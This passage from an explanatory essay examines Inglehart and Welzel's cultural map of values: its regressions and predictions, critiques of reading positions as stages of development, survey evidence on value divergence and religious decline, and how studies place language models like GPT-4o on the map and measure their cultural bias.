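|---|---|---|
| Income per head | 14% | 60% |
| Income per head and workforce | 45% | 61% |
| Income, workforce and years of communist rule | 63% | 74% |
| Income, workforce, communist rule and cultural zone | 80% | 84% |
| Cultural zone alone | 59% | 52% |

A society's wealth is a fairly good guide to its position between survival and self-expression. It is a poor guide to how traditional or secular the society is, and cultural zone is a much better one. Reading "traditional" as "not yet developed" therefore relies on the axis that is more weakly related to wealth.

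The results for industry also fit the theory poorly, since industrialization should move societies up the map. When the regression includes only income and the share of the workforce in industry, industry is the stronger predictor, with a standardized coefficient of 0.54. When years of communist rule and cultural zone are added, the coefficient falls to 0.04 and is not statistically significant. Ten more percentage points of the workforce in industry then raise the predicted score by less than 0.04, on a map about four units tall. Communist governments built heavy industry and suppressed religion at the same time, so the larger coefficient may partly reflect the effects of state atheism. These influences are hard to separate with 64 societies.

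The regressions also don't settle how much the economy contributes. Rich countries are concentrated in a few cultural zones, so heritage could explain much of what income could. Using a related set of regressions, Inglehart and Welzel calculate that economic factors account for between 26 and 76 percent of the differences on the horizontal axis, depending on "one's ideological preferences". They take the midpoint, 51 percent, and admit that this is very crude.

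### Predicting where societies would fall

Social scientists usually explain data they already have, but in *Exploring the Unknown*, Inglehart and Welzel tried to predict societies' positions on the map. They used four facts about each society: its income per head five years earlier, the structure of its workforce, its years of communist rule and its cultural zone. According to the abstract, the predictions cover 80 societies in the 1999–2001 surveys, but the tables cover 64.

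For the last of the four facts, Inglehart and Welzel calculated how far each zone's societies had departed, on average, in earlier surveys from the positions implied by the other three. They applied this average as a constant to every society in the zone. They had only five countries to draw on for the Islamic zone, so they treated Nigeria's Muslims and India's Muslims as two more countries.

The predictions missed by an average of 0.36 on the vertical axis and 0.37 on the horizontal. They were almost exactly right for South Africa and West Germany and furthest off for Sweden and Puerto Rico. Twelve of the 64 societies had not taken part in the survey before. The model did about as well on these twelve, most of which were poor, as on the others, with an average error of 0.34. Guessing the average position of all societies for each of the twelve would have produced an error of 0.99.

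This is impressive, though somewhat less so than Inglehart and Welzel suggest. They describe the typical error as a circle with a radius of 0.36, covering about two percent of the map. But a society whose actual position differs from the prediction by 0.36 on one dimension and 0.37 on the other is about 0.52 away from its predicted position. A circle with that radius has twice the area, or about four percent of the map.

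Inglehart and Welzel also appear to have estimated the formulas from the same 64 societies whose positions they then predicted. If so, the weights on income and workforce were based partly on the twelve newcomers, and only the constants for the cultural zones came entirely from earlier surveys. The exercise would then be a weaker test than a forecast of unseen results. They did make such forecasts in the same article, publishing expected positions for 122 societies before the surveys of 2005–2006.

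Some of those forecasts show how heavily the model relies on the cultural zones. Ethiopia, Mali, Niger and Zambia all receive the same position, −1.72 on the vertical axis and −0.40 on the horizontal. Inglehart and Welzel also expected 54 percent of people in each of the four to agree that men have more right to a scarce job than women. The forecasts are identical even though Ethiopia has an ancient Orthodox church and Niger is almost entirely Muslim. The model's inputs for the four countries differed only slightly, in income, and all four were very poor.

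Accurate predictions of this kind support the claim that wealth and history are associated with certain values, but they don't show that societies move along the route the theory describes. If no society had moved since 1981, the constants for the cultural zones would predict positions at least as well, because they come from earlier surveys of the same parts of the world. Inglehart and Welzel forecast movement only for rich societies and wrote that poor ones "will not necessarily show any movement".

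### Why a position is not a stage

Inglehart and Welzel qualify their theory in *Changing Mass Priorities*. They write that modernization changes direction between its industrial and postindustrial phases, and that economic collapse can reverse it. Their examples of reversal are Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain during the Great Depression and most of the Soviet successor states in the 1990s. They add that modernization doesn't automatically bring democracy, since industrial societies have also become fascist or communist.

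The theory can be tested even though societies can move in either direction, because the direction is supposed to depend on how secure people feel. If a country became steadily safer and richer for fifty years and its young people still gave the same answers as their grandparents, that would count against the theory.

Inglehart and Welzel also deny that modernization means becoming Western, let alone American. Japan had the highest secular-rational score of the 64 societies, ahead of Sweden. The United States is more traditional than their model predicts, even after allowing for the generally more traditional values of English-speaking countries, and Hines calls it a "deviant case". They also don't expect all societies to end up alike. Societies that change in the same direction at the same speed stay the same distance apart. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* they report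 that the cultural differences between postindustrial societies were as large in 2001 as in 1981.

These qualifications have a consequence that is easy to miss. On the revised theory, a society's position on either axis is roughly

position = a + b × development + c × heritage + error

where a, b and c are numbers that the regression estimates. A reader of the map sees only the left side of this equation. The same position can result from a high level of development combined with one heritage, or from a low level combined with another.

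Two countries can have the same score on one axis without being at the same stage of development. In the 1999–2001 data that Inglehart and Welzel report, the United States and India both scored −0.53 on the vertical axis, and Spain and El Salvador both scored 0.56 on the horizontal axis. Spain was several times richer than El Salvador, and the gap in wealth between the United States and India was even larger.

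Heritage can also outweigh any economic growth a country could plausibly expect. Inglehart and Welzel's formula puts a society in Protestant Europe and one in the Islamic zone about 1.3 units apart on the horizontal axis, even if they have the same income and workforce and no communist past. To close that gap through income alone, the Islamic-zone society would need roughly 43,000 dollars more per person each year, well above the average income in the United States at the time. Forty years of communist rule move a society's predicted position about 0.7 units up and 0.7 to the left.

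Puerto Rico was the most traditional of all 64 societies, with the lowest score on the vertical axis, yet it scored higher on self-expression than Finland or France. Several Latin American countries had similar but less extreme combinations. If societies normally become secular-rational first and turn to self-expression afterwards, these societies skipped a stage. Inglehart and Welzel can reply that the theory describes tendencies and that Catholic and colonial history lower Latin America's scores on the vertical axis. This is reasonable, but it means that a country's position doesn't show which stages it has been through or which one comes next.

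### Progress, retrogression and "human" development

The theory therefore supports only a weak order in time, in which a society that becomes more secure tends to move in a certain direction from wherever it starts. Inglehart and Welzel's wording often suggests a stronger one. *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* uses the labels "advanced" and "less-developed" for societies whose publics hold different values. It also says that the value systems of most low-income societies "continue to impose strong constraints on human self-expression", where "continue" implies that a change is due.

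The same book describes values as the result of modernization's driving forces and "the retarding influence of tradition". This doesn't match Inglehart and Welzel's own prediction formulas, which add or subtract points for a society's heritage. Confucian heritage adds more than a unit on the vertical axis, and the heritage of Protestant Europe raises scores on both axes. If secular-rational values are a later stage of development, then tradition has moved Japan forward. Calling tradition a retarding influence therefore requires leaving out Protestant and Confucian traditions.

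Other terms imply that some positions are better than others. When threats to survival push a society toward authoritarian rule, Inglehart and Welzel call the result "retrogression". They call societies that move the other way "humanistic" and "people-centered". Inglehart and Baker's abstract describes values that become "increasingly rational, tolerant, trusting, and participatory", qualities most readers would consider good.

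Inglehart and Welzel call the processes that develop autonomous choice "human development" because, they write, such choice is a specifically human ability. But people also pray, make vows and tend the graves of their great-grandparents, which no other animal does. A society in which more people did these things would also be developing a specifically human potential, and it would probably move down the map. So the fact that choice is specifically human can't show that it is the ability that matters most. Inglehart and Welzel may be right that it is, but they would need a moral argument to show it.

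However, they don't regard people with survival values as deficient. They say that everyone desires freedom but that people who grow up uncertain of surviving give it lower priority. On this view, a poor farmer who prefers order to free speech is responding sensibly to her situation. They rank the situation lower, and perhaps the institutions that come with it, rather than the farmer. Accounts of the map for a wider audience tend to lose this distinction. Hines reported the main qualifications accurately, but he also placed nations on a single scale on which the poor have "traditional" values, the middle-income "modern" ones and the rich "postmodern" ones, with Sweden at the top. He had used the scale at Kellogg, the food company, to invent a customer called Postmodern Pete.

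### Emancipative values

In *Freedom Rising* (2013), Welzel made the evaluation explicit. He replaced the self-expression axis with the index of emancipative values, the one whose comparability Sokolov later questioned. The term wasn't new, since Inglehart and Welzel had used it in a chapter title in 2005. The four groups of questions in the index ask:

- whether children should learn independence and imagination rather than obedience
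- whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are acceptable
- whether women should have the same claim as men to jobs, political leadership and university education
- whether ordinary people should have more say in government and at work, and whether free speech should be a priority

The index runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for the most emancipative answers.

A low score on this index means that people give less support to a list of freedoms that the reader can inspect. The score doesn't depend on whether they are unhappy or afraid to sign petitions. In this respect, "emancipative" describes the contents of the index better than "self-expression" described the old axis.

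"Emancipative" is also a more openly approving word. To emancipate someone is to release them from another's control. In these terms, a devout woman who believes that wives should obey their husbands is unemancipated, whatever she thinks of her life. Welzel renames the human development sequence "human empowerment" and argues that emancipative values strengthen civil society, encourage humanitarian norms and make people happier. Readers who share his belief in these freedoms will accept that a higher score is better, and readers who don't can at least see which belief they would have to dispute.

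Welzel's explanation of why people come to hold these values is less moralizing than the labels. Freedoms are more useful to people who have the means to exercise them, and he expects people to value freedoms more as they become more useful. For example, the right to travel abroad matters little to someone who can't afford the trip. He also rejects the idea of steady progress. In his account, states grew more oppressive over most of recorded history, and the trend reversed only recently.

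### The exchange with Adams and Orloff

Gender equality makes up a quarter of the emancipative index and was the subject of one of the sharper disputes over the theory. In *Rising Tide* (2003), Inglehart and the political scientist Pippa Norris argued that modernization brings growing support for gender equality. In an article that same year, they wrote that Muslim and Western publics largely agree about democracy and differ mainly over gender and sexual freedom. Adams and Orloff criticized the modernization framework behind such arguments in *Defending Modernity?* (2005). Writing after the attacks of September 2001 and the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, they pointed out that gender had become an explicit issue in the conflict between Western powers and Islamist movements, and that these movements drew energy from opposing the freedoms of Western women.

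If they are right about this, it is a problem for a theory of stages. A man who opposes women's freedom because he associates it with an occupying army has formed his view recently, in reaction to the West, rather than kept one that Western societies once held and outgrew. This is an example of Tipps and Wallerstein's complaint that modernization theorists ignored outside causes.

Inglehart and Norris wrote a reply defending the modernization approach to gender equality. The revised theory avoids some faults of the older one, but *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* addresses causes outside a society mainly in economic terms. Inglehart and Welzel cite research showing that poor countries with more foreign trade and investment grew faster than those with less. They also point to Taiwan and South Korea, which grew rich through exports and then became democracies. This evidence is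 a strong reply to Wallerstein's claim that the world economy keeps poor countries poor, but it has little bearing on outside causes such as wars and occupations.

The theory can explain part of the effect of war, because war makes people insecure and insecurity should strengthen survival values. But Adams and Orloff's observation also applies to people who are in no danger themselves. A prosperous student in Cairo might reject gender equality because of the news she sees from Baghdad. If enough students did, a growing economy could produce a generation that favours equality less than its parents do, the opposite of what the scarcity and socialization hypotheses imply.

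## Whether societies have moved through the stages

Reading the map as an order in time means assuming that Sweden was once roughly like Jordan is today and that Jordan is becoming more like present-day Sweden.

Some invented numbers show how this can go wrong. Suppose a rich country scores 2 units higher than a poor one on one of the map's axes and has 40,000 dollars more income per person. It would be natural to conclude that each extra 10,000 dollars moves a country half a unit. But if heritage accounts for 1.5 of the 2 units, the poor country will have moved only 0.5 units by the time it is equally rich. Following a single country avoids this error, because its heritage is the same at both dates and cancels out:

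later position − earlier position = b × growth + error

Here b is the effect of development, and the error term includes the effects of anything else that changed between surveys. Estimating b requires surveys of the same countries many years apart.

### Reading history sideways

European scholars of the late 1700s and 1800s had no such surveys. As the sociologist Arland Thornton explains in *Summary of Arland Thornton's Reading History Sideways and its Main Arguments*, they believed that all societies develop along the same path at different speeds. To find out what England had been like centuries earlier, they looked at societies of their own time that they considered less developed. Thornton calls this method "reading history sideways", also the title of his 2005 book.

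His main example is the family. In the scholars' day, people in north-west Europe married late, chose their own spouses and lived in small households, and many never married. In much of the rest of the world, including Russia, the Middle East, China and India, people married young, parents arranged the marriages, and households were larger. The scholars put their own region at the top of the scale, so they concluded that its families had once been like the others and had gone through a great transformation sometime before they wrote.

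From the 1960s, historians looked for this transformation and could not find it. The small households and weak parental control were centuries old, and the University of Michigan's *Family Myths* dates love matches to as early as the 1300s. The older scholars had been right about how Europe differed from China in their own time but wrong about Europe's past. Ruggles's *Response to Thornton's response to my critique of Reading History Sideways* (2006) still disputed parts of Thornton's argument a year after the book appeared.

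The example shows only that the method can fail. This matters for the map because a gap between two countries may be older than the development that supposedly caused it. Sweden was already rich when the survey programme began in 1981, so we don't know whether Swedish farmers in 1850 would have answered the ten questions as Jordanians do now.

Thornton also argues that belief in stages has itself changed the world. He calls this belief *developmental idealism*, the idea that modern societies are good, that modern families are small and let the young choose whom to marry, and that the two go together. In his account, it helped to lower birth rates and delay marriage in many countries, often after people had adapted it to local custom. This makes any later change harder to interpret. If a couple in a poor country has two children because they have learned that modern families are small, their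 country moves in the direction modernization theory predicts, but not because people are more secure.

### Forty years of diverging values

In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) used data from 406,185 people in 76 countries that had taken part in at least two of the World Values Survey's seven waves between 1981 and 2022. The survey interviews new people in each wave, so the data track countries over time, not individuals. From the 1,011 items in the combined data, they chose 40 that appeared in every wave and concern values in a broad sense.

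They rescaled each question from 0 to 1, averaged the answers within countries, and measured the differences between countries in two ways. For a question, *value variation* is the standard deviation of the country averages. For a country, *value distinctiveness* is its average distance from the world median:

D = (|n₁ − m₁| + |n₂ − m₂| + … + |n₄₀ − m₄₀|) / 40

where n is the country's average on a question and m is the median of all countries. For example, Albania averaged 0.57 on whether children should learn hard work, when the median was 0.55, so its distance on that question was 0.02.

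Both measures rose, which indicates that countries were becoming less alike. Their answers diverged on 27 of the 40 questions, and most of all on the seven about homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide, abortion and obedience in children. Between the first and last waves, the standard deviation grew by 141 percent for homosexuality, 94 percent for prostitution, 61 percent for euthanasia and 42 percent for obedience. Answers diverged more on questions closely related to emancipative values (a correlation of 0.54), while a close relation to secular values made no clear difference.

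Differences widened mostly between rich Western countries and the rest. On those seven questions, average answers became more emancipative in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and stayed about the same in Asia and Africa.

A survey that adds a wider range of countries will record more variety even if nobody changes their mind. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with 33 countries that had taken part in the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s. These countries also moved apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but the differences between them did not change significantly in the 2010s.

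The table shows the two pairs of countries that they discuss in most detail.

| Question | Countries | Earlier survey | Later survey | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children should learn obedience | Australia, Pakistan | 39%, 32% | 18%, 49% | 7, then 31 points |
| Divorce is justifiable (0 to 1) | Australia, Pakistan | 0.45, 0.10 | 0.74, 0.15 | 0.35, then 0.59 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | Canada, Hong Kong | 0.49, 0.29 | 0.74, 0.44 | 0.20, then 0.30 |
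| Children should learn responsibility | Canada, Hong Kong | 53%, 19% | 47%, 52% | 34, then 5 points |

Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on obedience, which Pakistanis had originally valued less than Australians did. Both countries became more accepting of divorce, but Australia changed much faster.

Canada and Hong Kong had similar incomes in both 2000 and 2020. Hong Kong's acceptance of homosexuality in 2020 was close to Canada's in 2000, so it appears to be following the same path about twenty years later. On responsibility (the last row), the two moved in opposite directions and converged.

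### What a widening gap can rule out

If two countries are heading for the same destination, the gap between them must close by the time both arrive, but it can widen along the way if one starts earlier or moves faster. Forty years of widening therefore count against the old forecast that societies were already becoming alike, but they don't rule out a single path.

Suppose that acceptance of divorce rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 over sixty years in every country, starting in 1960 in one country and in 2000 in another. The gap between these two countries grows from zero in 1960 to 0.53 in 2000, stays there until the first country finishes in 2020, and then shrinks to zero by 2060. Someone with surveys from 1981 to 2022 would see the gap widen and then level off.

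Jackson and Medvedev found roughly this pattern on the seven most divergent questions. Divergence increased most clearly in the first five waves and then levelled off. But countries would also stop diverging if they had stopped changing, so we can't tell from the levelling-off whether the gap will close.

Talhelm (2026) points out in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* that Inglehart expected societies to follow "parallel trajectories" with constant gaps between them. But Inglehart and Welzel also forecast movement only for rich societies, and if rich societies move while poor ones stand still, the gaps will widen. In this respect, the divergence supports them. Wealth also accounts for the trend statistically. When Jackson and Medvedev added income per head and four other national characteristics to their model, time no longer predicted how distinctive countries were, and income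 was the only characteristic that clearly mattered.

Inglehart and Welzel cite the high correlations between successive waves as evidence of stability, but these correlations don't show whether countries have moved further apart. If every country doubled its distance from the average between two waves, all the gaps between countries would double and the correlation would still be 1.

A regional difference is harder to reconcile with the theory. Richer countries had more distinctive values in Europe, but not in Asia or Africa. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that growing wealth made Western countries more emancipative but didn't have the same effect on most others. However, distinctiveness is a poor test of the theory because it ignores direction. An Asian country that starts below the world median on acceptance of divorce and rises to meet it becomes less distinctive, even though it has moved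 as Inglehart and Welzel would predict.

### Reversals after 1990

Inglehart and Welzel acknowledge that most of the Soviet successor states moved toward survival values when their economies collapsed in the 1990s. In *After Postmaterialism* (2016), Inglehart complained that the sociologist Robert Brym had treated any such move as a refutation, as if the theory predicted more self-expression regardless of economic conditions.

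A rapid reversal fits the scarcity hypothesis better than the socialization hypothesis. In five years, new adults replace about a twelfth of a population aged 18 to 77. Even if every newcomer gave the opposite answer to the person they replaced, the national average could move by at most about a twelfth of the scale. Any larger shift means that people who were already adults changed their answers. Some may simply have become unhappier. In *Human Values and Modernization*, Korotayev, Zinkina and Meshcherina (2019) suspect that widespread unhappiness in post-communist countries influenced Inglehart and Welzel's correlations.

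The years after the collapse are a better test. If insecurity alone had pushed Russians toward survival values, the economic recovery of the 2000s should have brought many of them back. Alexeev, Pyle and Wang (2023) present survey evidence that support for liberal reform fell further in Russia than in other post-communist countries, and that this early turn still has effects today. They suspect that national liberation partly made up for the economic pain elsewhere. According to IQ.HSE, a research news site of Russia's Higher School of Economics, another possible cause is that elites who wanted to rebuild national identity after the collapse encouraged a revival of traditional values.

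Politics may also help explain why former communist countries diverged. Akaliyski and Welzel (2020), in *Clashing Values*, found that Europe's cultural divide no longer followed the old Iron Curtain and that a new divide had formed, most visibly in emancipative values. According to Talhelm, values converged among European Union members between 1992 and 2011, while members and other European countries grew further apart. This doesn't prove that membership changed people's values, because the countries that joined may already have been changing faster.

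*Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* (2025) compares answers from 2018 and 2022, before and after the worst of the pandemic. As the scarcity hypothesis would predict, city dwellers came to attach less importance to self-direction and to universalism, which includes concern for the environment. The hypothesis would also predict that security, conformity and tradition became more important, but none of them changed significantly.

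### Generations and religion

Generational change is slower than the effect of a crisis and should be harder to reverse. Some of the most extensive evidence concerns religion. Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues propose in *The three stages of religious decline around the world* (2025) that societies give up religion in a fixed order. Attendance at worship falls first, then the importance of religion in people's lives, and finally the number who identify with a religion. They argue that people drop the most demanding part first. The change happens mostly between generations, because parents who no longer practise a faith find it harder to pass on.

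Stolz and colleagues compared adults under 40 with older ones in Pew Research Center surveys from 111 countries. In Senegal, a very religious country, the young differed from their elders only in attending worship less. In Denmark, one of the most secular, they differed mainly in being less likely to identify with a religion. Countries in between tended to have gaps on all three measures. The results fit the proposed order, but this part of the study also infers change over time from differences between countries. Stolz and colleagues acknowledge assuming that religious countries will move toward the position of secular ones.

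They also followed 17 countries through at least five waves of surveys, which cover only about forty years. To study a longer period, they placed the countries along a much longer imaginary timeline, with the more religious ones earlier, and assumed that all of them change at the same average speed. On these assumptions, the whole process takes nearly 250 years and the three declines come in the expected order. Argentina and Australia fit this pattern well, but South Africa became more religious on all three measures.

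Eastern post-communist countries such as Russia and Georgia don't fit either. Young people there are about as religious as their elders, and sometimes more so. Stolz and colleagues attribute this to communist repression followed by a nationalist revival. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

The direction of change can also depend on the period studied. In *Religion's Sudden Decline* (2021), Inglehart compared two periods in 49 countries. People in 33 of them became more religious from 1981 to 2007, but people in 43 became less religious from 2007 to about 2020. *The longitudinal associations of material security and belief in God* cites Inglehart's work as evidence that secularization is worldwide and has recently intensified.

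Inglehart explained the delay with a tipping point. When many children died young, religions upheld rules that kept birth rates high, such as those against abortion, divorce and homosexuality. Better health made these rules less necessary, but people kept following them as long as most of their neighbours did. Once most people supported free choice, social pressure began to favour it. This could explain why some countries change suddenly while others seem not to change at all. It also makes the theory harder to test, since any country that isn't changing may not have reached its tipping point yet.

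### The backlash thesis

Norris and Inglehart had used a similar idea in *Cultural Backlash* (2019) to explain the rise of authoritarian populists such as Donald Trump. They argued that as younger, more liberal generations grew in number, many older, more religious and less educated people in Western countries felt that they were losing their society and turned to politicians who promised to restore it. Because older people are more likely to vote, such politicians can win elections while the population as a whole is still becoming more liberal. If so, a populist victory doesn't show that a country's average values have moved backwards.

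The political scientist Armin Schäfer re-examined the European evidence in 2022. He found that the generations differed less than the thesis requires and that older voters were not especially drawn to these parties. The finding about voters weakens the explanation of populism but has little bearing on value change. The small differences between generations matter more here, because replacing one generation with another can't change the national average much if the two give similar answers.

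### Multiple modernities

The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt offered an alternative to the idea of stages. In the opening essay of *Multiple Modernities*, a 2000 special issue of *Dædalus*, he accepted that modernizing societies shared some broad trends, including urbanization, mass education and more individualistic attitudes. But he argued that they organized these areas of life in very different ways, and that the results were modern and not simply left over from the past.

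For Eisenstadt, a central feature of modernity is that people stop taking the social order for granted. They can imagine alternatives and try to bring them about through politics. By this standard, Soviet communism was modern, and so are fundamentalist movements that reject the West, because they want to remake society according to a programme. Many members of such movements would fall near the traditional end of the cultural map, since they revere God and respect religious authority, but Eisenstadt would not have concluded that they belonged to an earlier age.

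The idea's main weakness is that it seems to fit almost any pattern of values. Talhelm makes a more definite proposal, comparing modernization to water on a seed. He suggests that people use new wealth to do more of what they already valued, so cultural differences grow. The table compares these accounts' predictions.

| Account | Gaps between countries | Effect of growing wealth on values |
|---|---|---|
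| One shared destination | Close eventually | Same direction everywhere |
| Inglehart's parallel trajectories | Stay about the same if countries develop at the same speed | Same direction everywhere |
| Eisenstadt's multiple modernities | Need not close | Direction can depend on the society |
| Talhelm's seeds | Grow | Each society moves further toward what it already valued |

Talhelm's own evidence comes from China, where growing paddy rice forced neighbours to share water and labour. The rice-growing regions are still more collectivist than the wheat-growing ones. He measured collectivism from census figures such as those on divorce, living alone and three-generation households. Between 1982 and 2020, income per head in China rose from about 100 to 10,000 dollars, and the correlation between rice farming and collectivism rose from 0.18 to 0.38. Incomes grew slightly faster in the rice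 provinces, so if growth made people individualistic, the rice and wheat provinces should have become more alike.

But with only about thirty provinces, a rise of that size could be due to chance. Talhelm also expects his model to work better for attitudes than for behaviour that depends on money, such as living alone, and his Chinese index measures that sort of behaviour.

Korotayev and colleagues used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's measures of values to try to determine whether stages or lasting differences between civilizations better explain how values vary with modernization. In both Europe and the East (Asia and North Africa), people in more modernized countries were more open to change. They also put less emphasis on power and achievement in Europe, but more in the East. One possible explanation is that the East is at an earlier stage and that this emphasis fades later, as the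 low scores of Japan and Taiwan suggest. Korotayev and colleagues concluded that differences between civilizations explained more of the contrast. But they compared countries without following any over time, so they couldn't check either explanation against actual change.

Jackson and Medvedev's results partly support both sides. In every wave, similar wealth was the best predictor of similar values, as Inglehart and Welzel would expect. But geographical closeness became a better predictor over time (its coefficient rose from 0.16 to 0.35), which suggests that neighbouring countries were becoming more alike even as the world's regions moved apart.

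To test a revised stage theory against multiple modernities, researchers would need to follow several regions as they grow more secure, and then until a generation has grown up there. If b, the effect of development, is positive everywhere, the stage theory could still be right even if the countries remain far apart. If b stays near zero or turns negative in some regions after decades of security, Eisenstadt is closer to the truth.

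The Gulf states are a promising test case. Jackson and Medvedev point out that growing wealth has not reduced religiosity in the Middle East. They suggest that Saudi Arabia and Qatar may not have been rich for long enough, or that Islam has become a way for Arab countries to distinguish themselves from the West. If the great-grandchildren of people who lived through the oil boom are just as devout, the first explanation will be hard to maintain.

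### A common direction or a fixed sequence

Even if development pushed values in the same direction everywhere, societies might not go through the same stages. A common direction requires only that b has the same sign in every country, while a fixed sequence also requires certain changes to come before others, such as secular-rational values before self-expression values.

The evidence for a common direction is strongest for family behaviour. Even Talhelm, who doubts that cultures are converging, accepts that modernization fairly consistently lowers birth rates and raises divorce rates. But related attitudes can change at very different speeds. *General perception of the diversification of child-rearing environments in Japan*, published in 2026, reports that 88 percent of Japanese respondents in 1992 thought that married couples should have children. By 2021, 55 percent of men and 37 percent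 of women did. Over roughly the same period, the share who thought that being a housewife was as fulfilling as paid work fell from over 70 percent to about 65 percent.

A sequence is harder to establish because it requires several surveys of each country. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) classifies the paths of individual countries, but only 40 countries met its requirements, and most of those had just three usable surveys. Most rich countries had industrialized long before the surveys began in 1981, so the surveys don't cover the phase in which these countries were supposed to become secular.

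South Korea and China are among the few countries whose economies moved a long way from farming toward services while the survey was running, and both took part at least five times. But they already scored high on the vertical axis because of their Confucian heritage, so even they are poor tests of whether secular values have to come first.

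## How AI studies place language models on the map and score them

Researchers place a language model on the cultural map by treating it as one more survey respondent. They ask it the ten questions, run its answers through the calculation that produced the countries' coordinates, and measure how far its point is from each country's. Tao and colleagues published a version of this procedure in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024, and several later studies reuse it.

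### Asking a model the ten questions

Each prompt has two parts. The first describes the respondent ("You are an average human being responding to the following survey question"). The second gives the question and the permitted answers, and instructs the model not to give reasons. Small changes of wording can alter a model's answer, so Tao and colleagues wrote ten versions of the description, with phrases such as "typical person" and "world citizen" in place of "average human being". They also set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero, so that it nearly always gives its most probable answer.

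Next, they standardized the model's answers with the averages and standard deviations of the human survey, and applied the weights they had calculated from 393,536 interviews. The model therefore has no influence on the axes or on where the countries fall. The ten versions of the prompt give ten points, and their average is the model's position. Its distance d from a country is the length of the straight line between them:

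d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

where (x₁, y₁) is the model's position and (x₂, y₂) the country's. Tao and colleagues interpret a short distance as cultural alignment and a long one as cultural bias.

This calculation ignores two differences between a model and a national sample. A model told to answer as an "average human being" must say how proud it is of its nationality and whether it has signed a petition, although such a person has no particular nationality and no record of signing petitions. A country's position is also an average of many people's answers, so Sweden could average 10 on whether homosexuality is justifiable only if every Swede in the sample chose 10. A model can score 10 with a single answer, so it can land beyond every country on the map while giving the same answers as many individual Swedes.

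OpenAI released the five models in the study between May 2020 and May 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them. The table gives results for the four most recent of the five. The last two columns show averages over all the countries, the first for a prompt that names no country and the second for a prompt that names one.

| Model | Nearest country | Farthest country | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named |
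|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20) | Jordan (4.10) | 2.42 | 1.57 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21) | Jordan (4.34) | 2.71 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86) | Jordan (4.19) | 2.69 | 1.65 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24) | Jordan (5.14) | 3.35 | 2.83 |

All five models leaned toward self-expression values. They varied more on the vertical axis, with no trend over time. Tao and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the lean, including the English prompts, skewed training text and the values of an American development team, but their study can't separate the effects of these causes.

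### What the distance ranks

An invented example shows what kind of ranking the distances produce. Suppose a model is at (3, 0.5), country A at (2, 1) and country B at (−1, −1). The distances are

A: √((3 − 2)² + (0.5 − 1)²) = √1.25 ≈ 1.12

B: √((3 + 1)² + (0.5 + 1)²) = √18.25 ≈ 4.27

Flipping both axes puts the model at (−3, −0.5), A at (−2, −1) and B at (1, 1), and the model is still 1.12 from A and 4.27 from B. But if a new version of the model lands at (−1.5, −0.5) on the original axes, it will be 3.81 from A and 0.71 from B, so the order reverses even though nobody in either country has changed their views.

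The distance ranks countries by how close they are to a particular AI product. Country A's 1.12 could change with the next software update, so it is not a measure of the country's merit.

A list of countries by their distance from a language model can look very much like a ranking by development because of where the models have landed on the map. When a model is far to the right of a country, the vertical gap between them hardly affects the distance. A vertical gap of one unit adds 0.62 to the distance if the horizontal gap is half a unit, but only 0.12 if the horizontal gap is four units. Countries on the left of the map are therefore listed roughly from right to left. Wealth is a fairly good guide to a country's horizontal position, so rich countries tend to be near the top of the list and poor ones near the bottom. If a model answered like an average Ghanaian, much of the list would be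 reversed.

The list resembles a wealth ranking only loosely. GPT-4o was 2.40 from Taiwan but only about 1.57 from Uruguay, which is poorer. Missing data probably also make the resemblance look stronger than it is. Tao and colleagues dropped five countries, including Kuwait and Qatar, which are both rich. Qatar, one of the richest countries in the world, belongs in the lower left corner of the map and would probably have been near the bottom of the list.

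### Naming the country in the prompt

Tao and colleagues also tested a remedy they call cultural prompting. They changed the description in the prompt to "an average human being born in Jordan and living in Jordan", and did the same for each of the other 106 countries and territories. This gives the model a separate position on the map for each one, and the score is the distance between that position and the country's actual position.

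Naming the country in the prompt reduced GPT-4o's distance from 71 percent of countries. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan, which had been the worst match, but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, which had been the closest. GPT-4o therefore imitated Jordan much better than Finland when the prompt named the country. The results for Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland were about as bad as Finland's.

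Some of this was bound to happen, because a model that starts 0.20 from Finland can move only slightly closer with a new prompt but could move much further away. Exaggeration may be another cause. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, reports early trials in which Johnson told Google models to adopt a persona. This could amplify stereotypes, so she left personas out of her own benchmark. If GPT-4o also exaggerates when asked to answer as a Finn, those answers could be further from real Finns' views than its ordinary answers are.

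Which of the two lists matters more depends on how people use chatbots. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, point out that people don't begin their questions by saying which country they are in. A Jordanian who asks for help with a letter will usually get the model's default behaviour, so the default distances better reflect what most users encounter. The distances after cultural prompting are more relevant to someone using a model to simulate Jordanians.

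*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) extends both results to newer models. It found that naming the country also helps with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It also describes software that searches automatically for prompts that shorten the distance on the map, which makes the distance a target to minimize as well as a measurement. The search often brought further gains, although some countries remained outliers.

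Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, used the same projection to study invented people. They listed ten cultural traits, such as religiosity and national pride, and had one of OpenAI's open-weight models write a persona for each of the 93,312 possible combinations. Without a persona, the model's answers placed it in the upper right of the map, the secular and self-expressive quarter. With the personas, its answers covered a much larger area than the world's countries do. Greco and colleagues attribute this to individuals varying more than national averages do. The wider spread also shows that a model's default position does not limit the answers it can produce.

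### How stable the positions are

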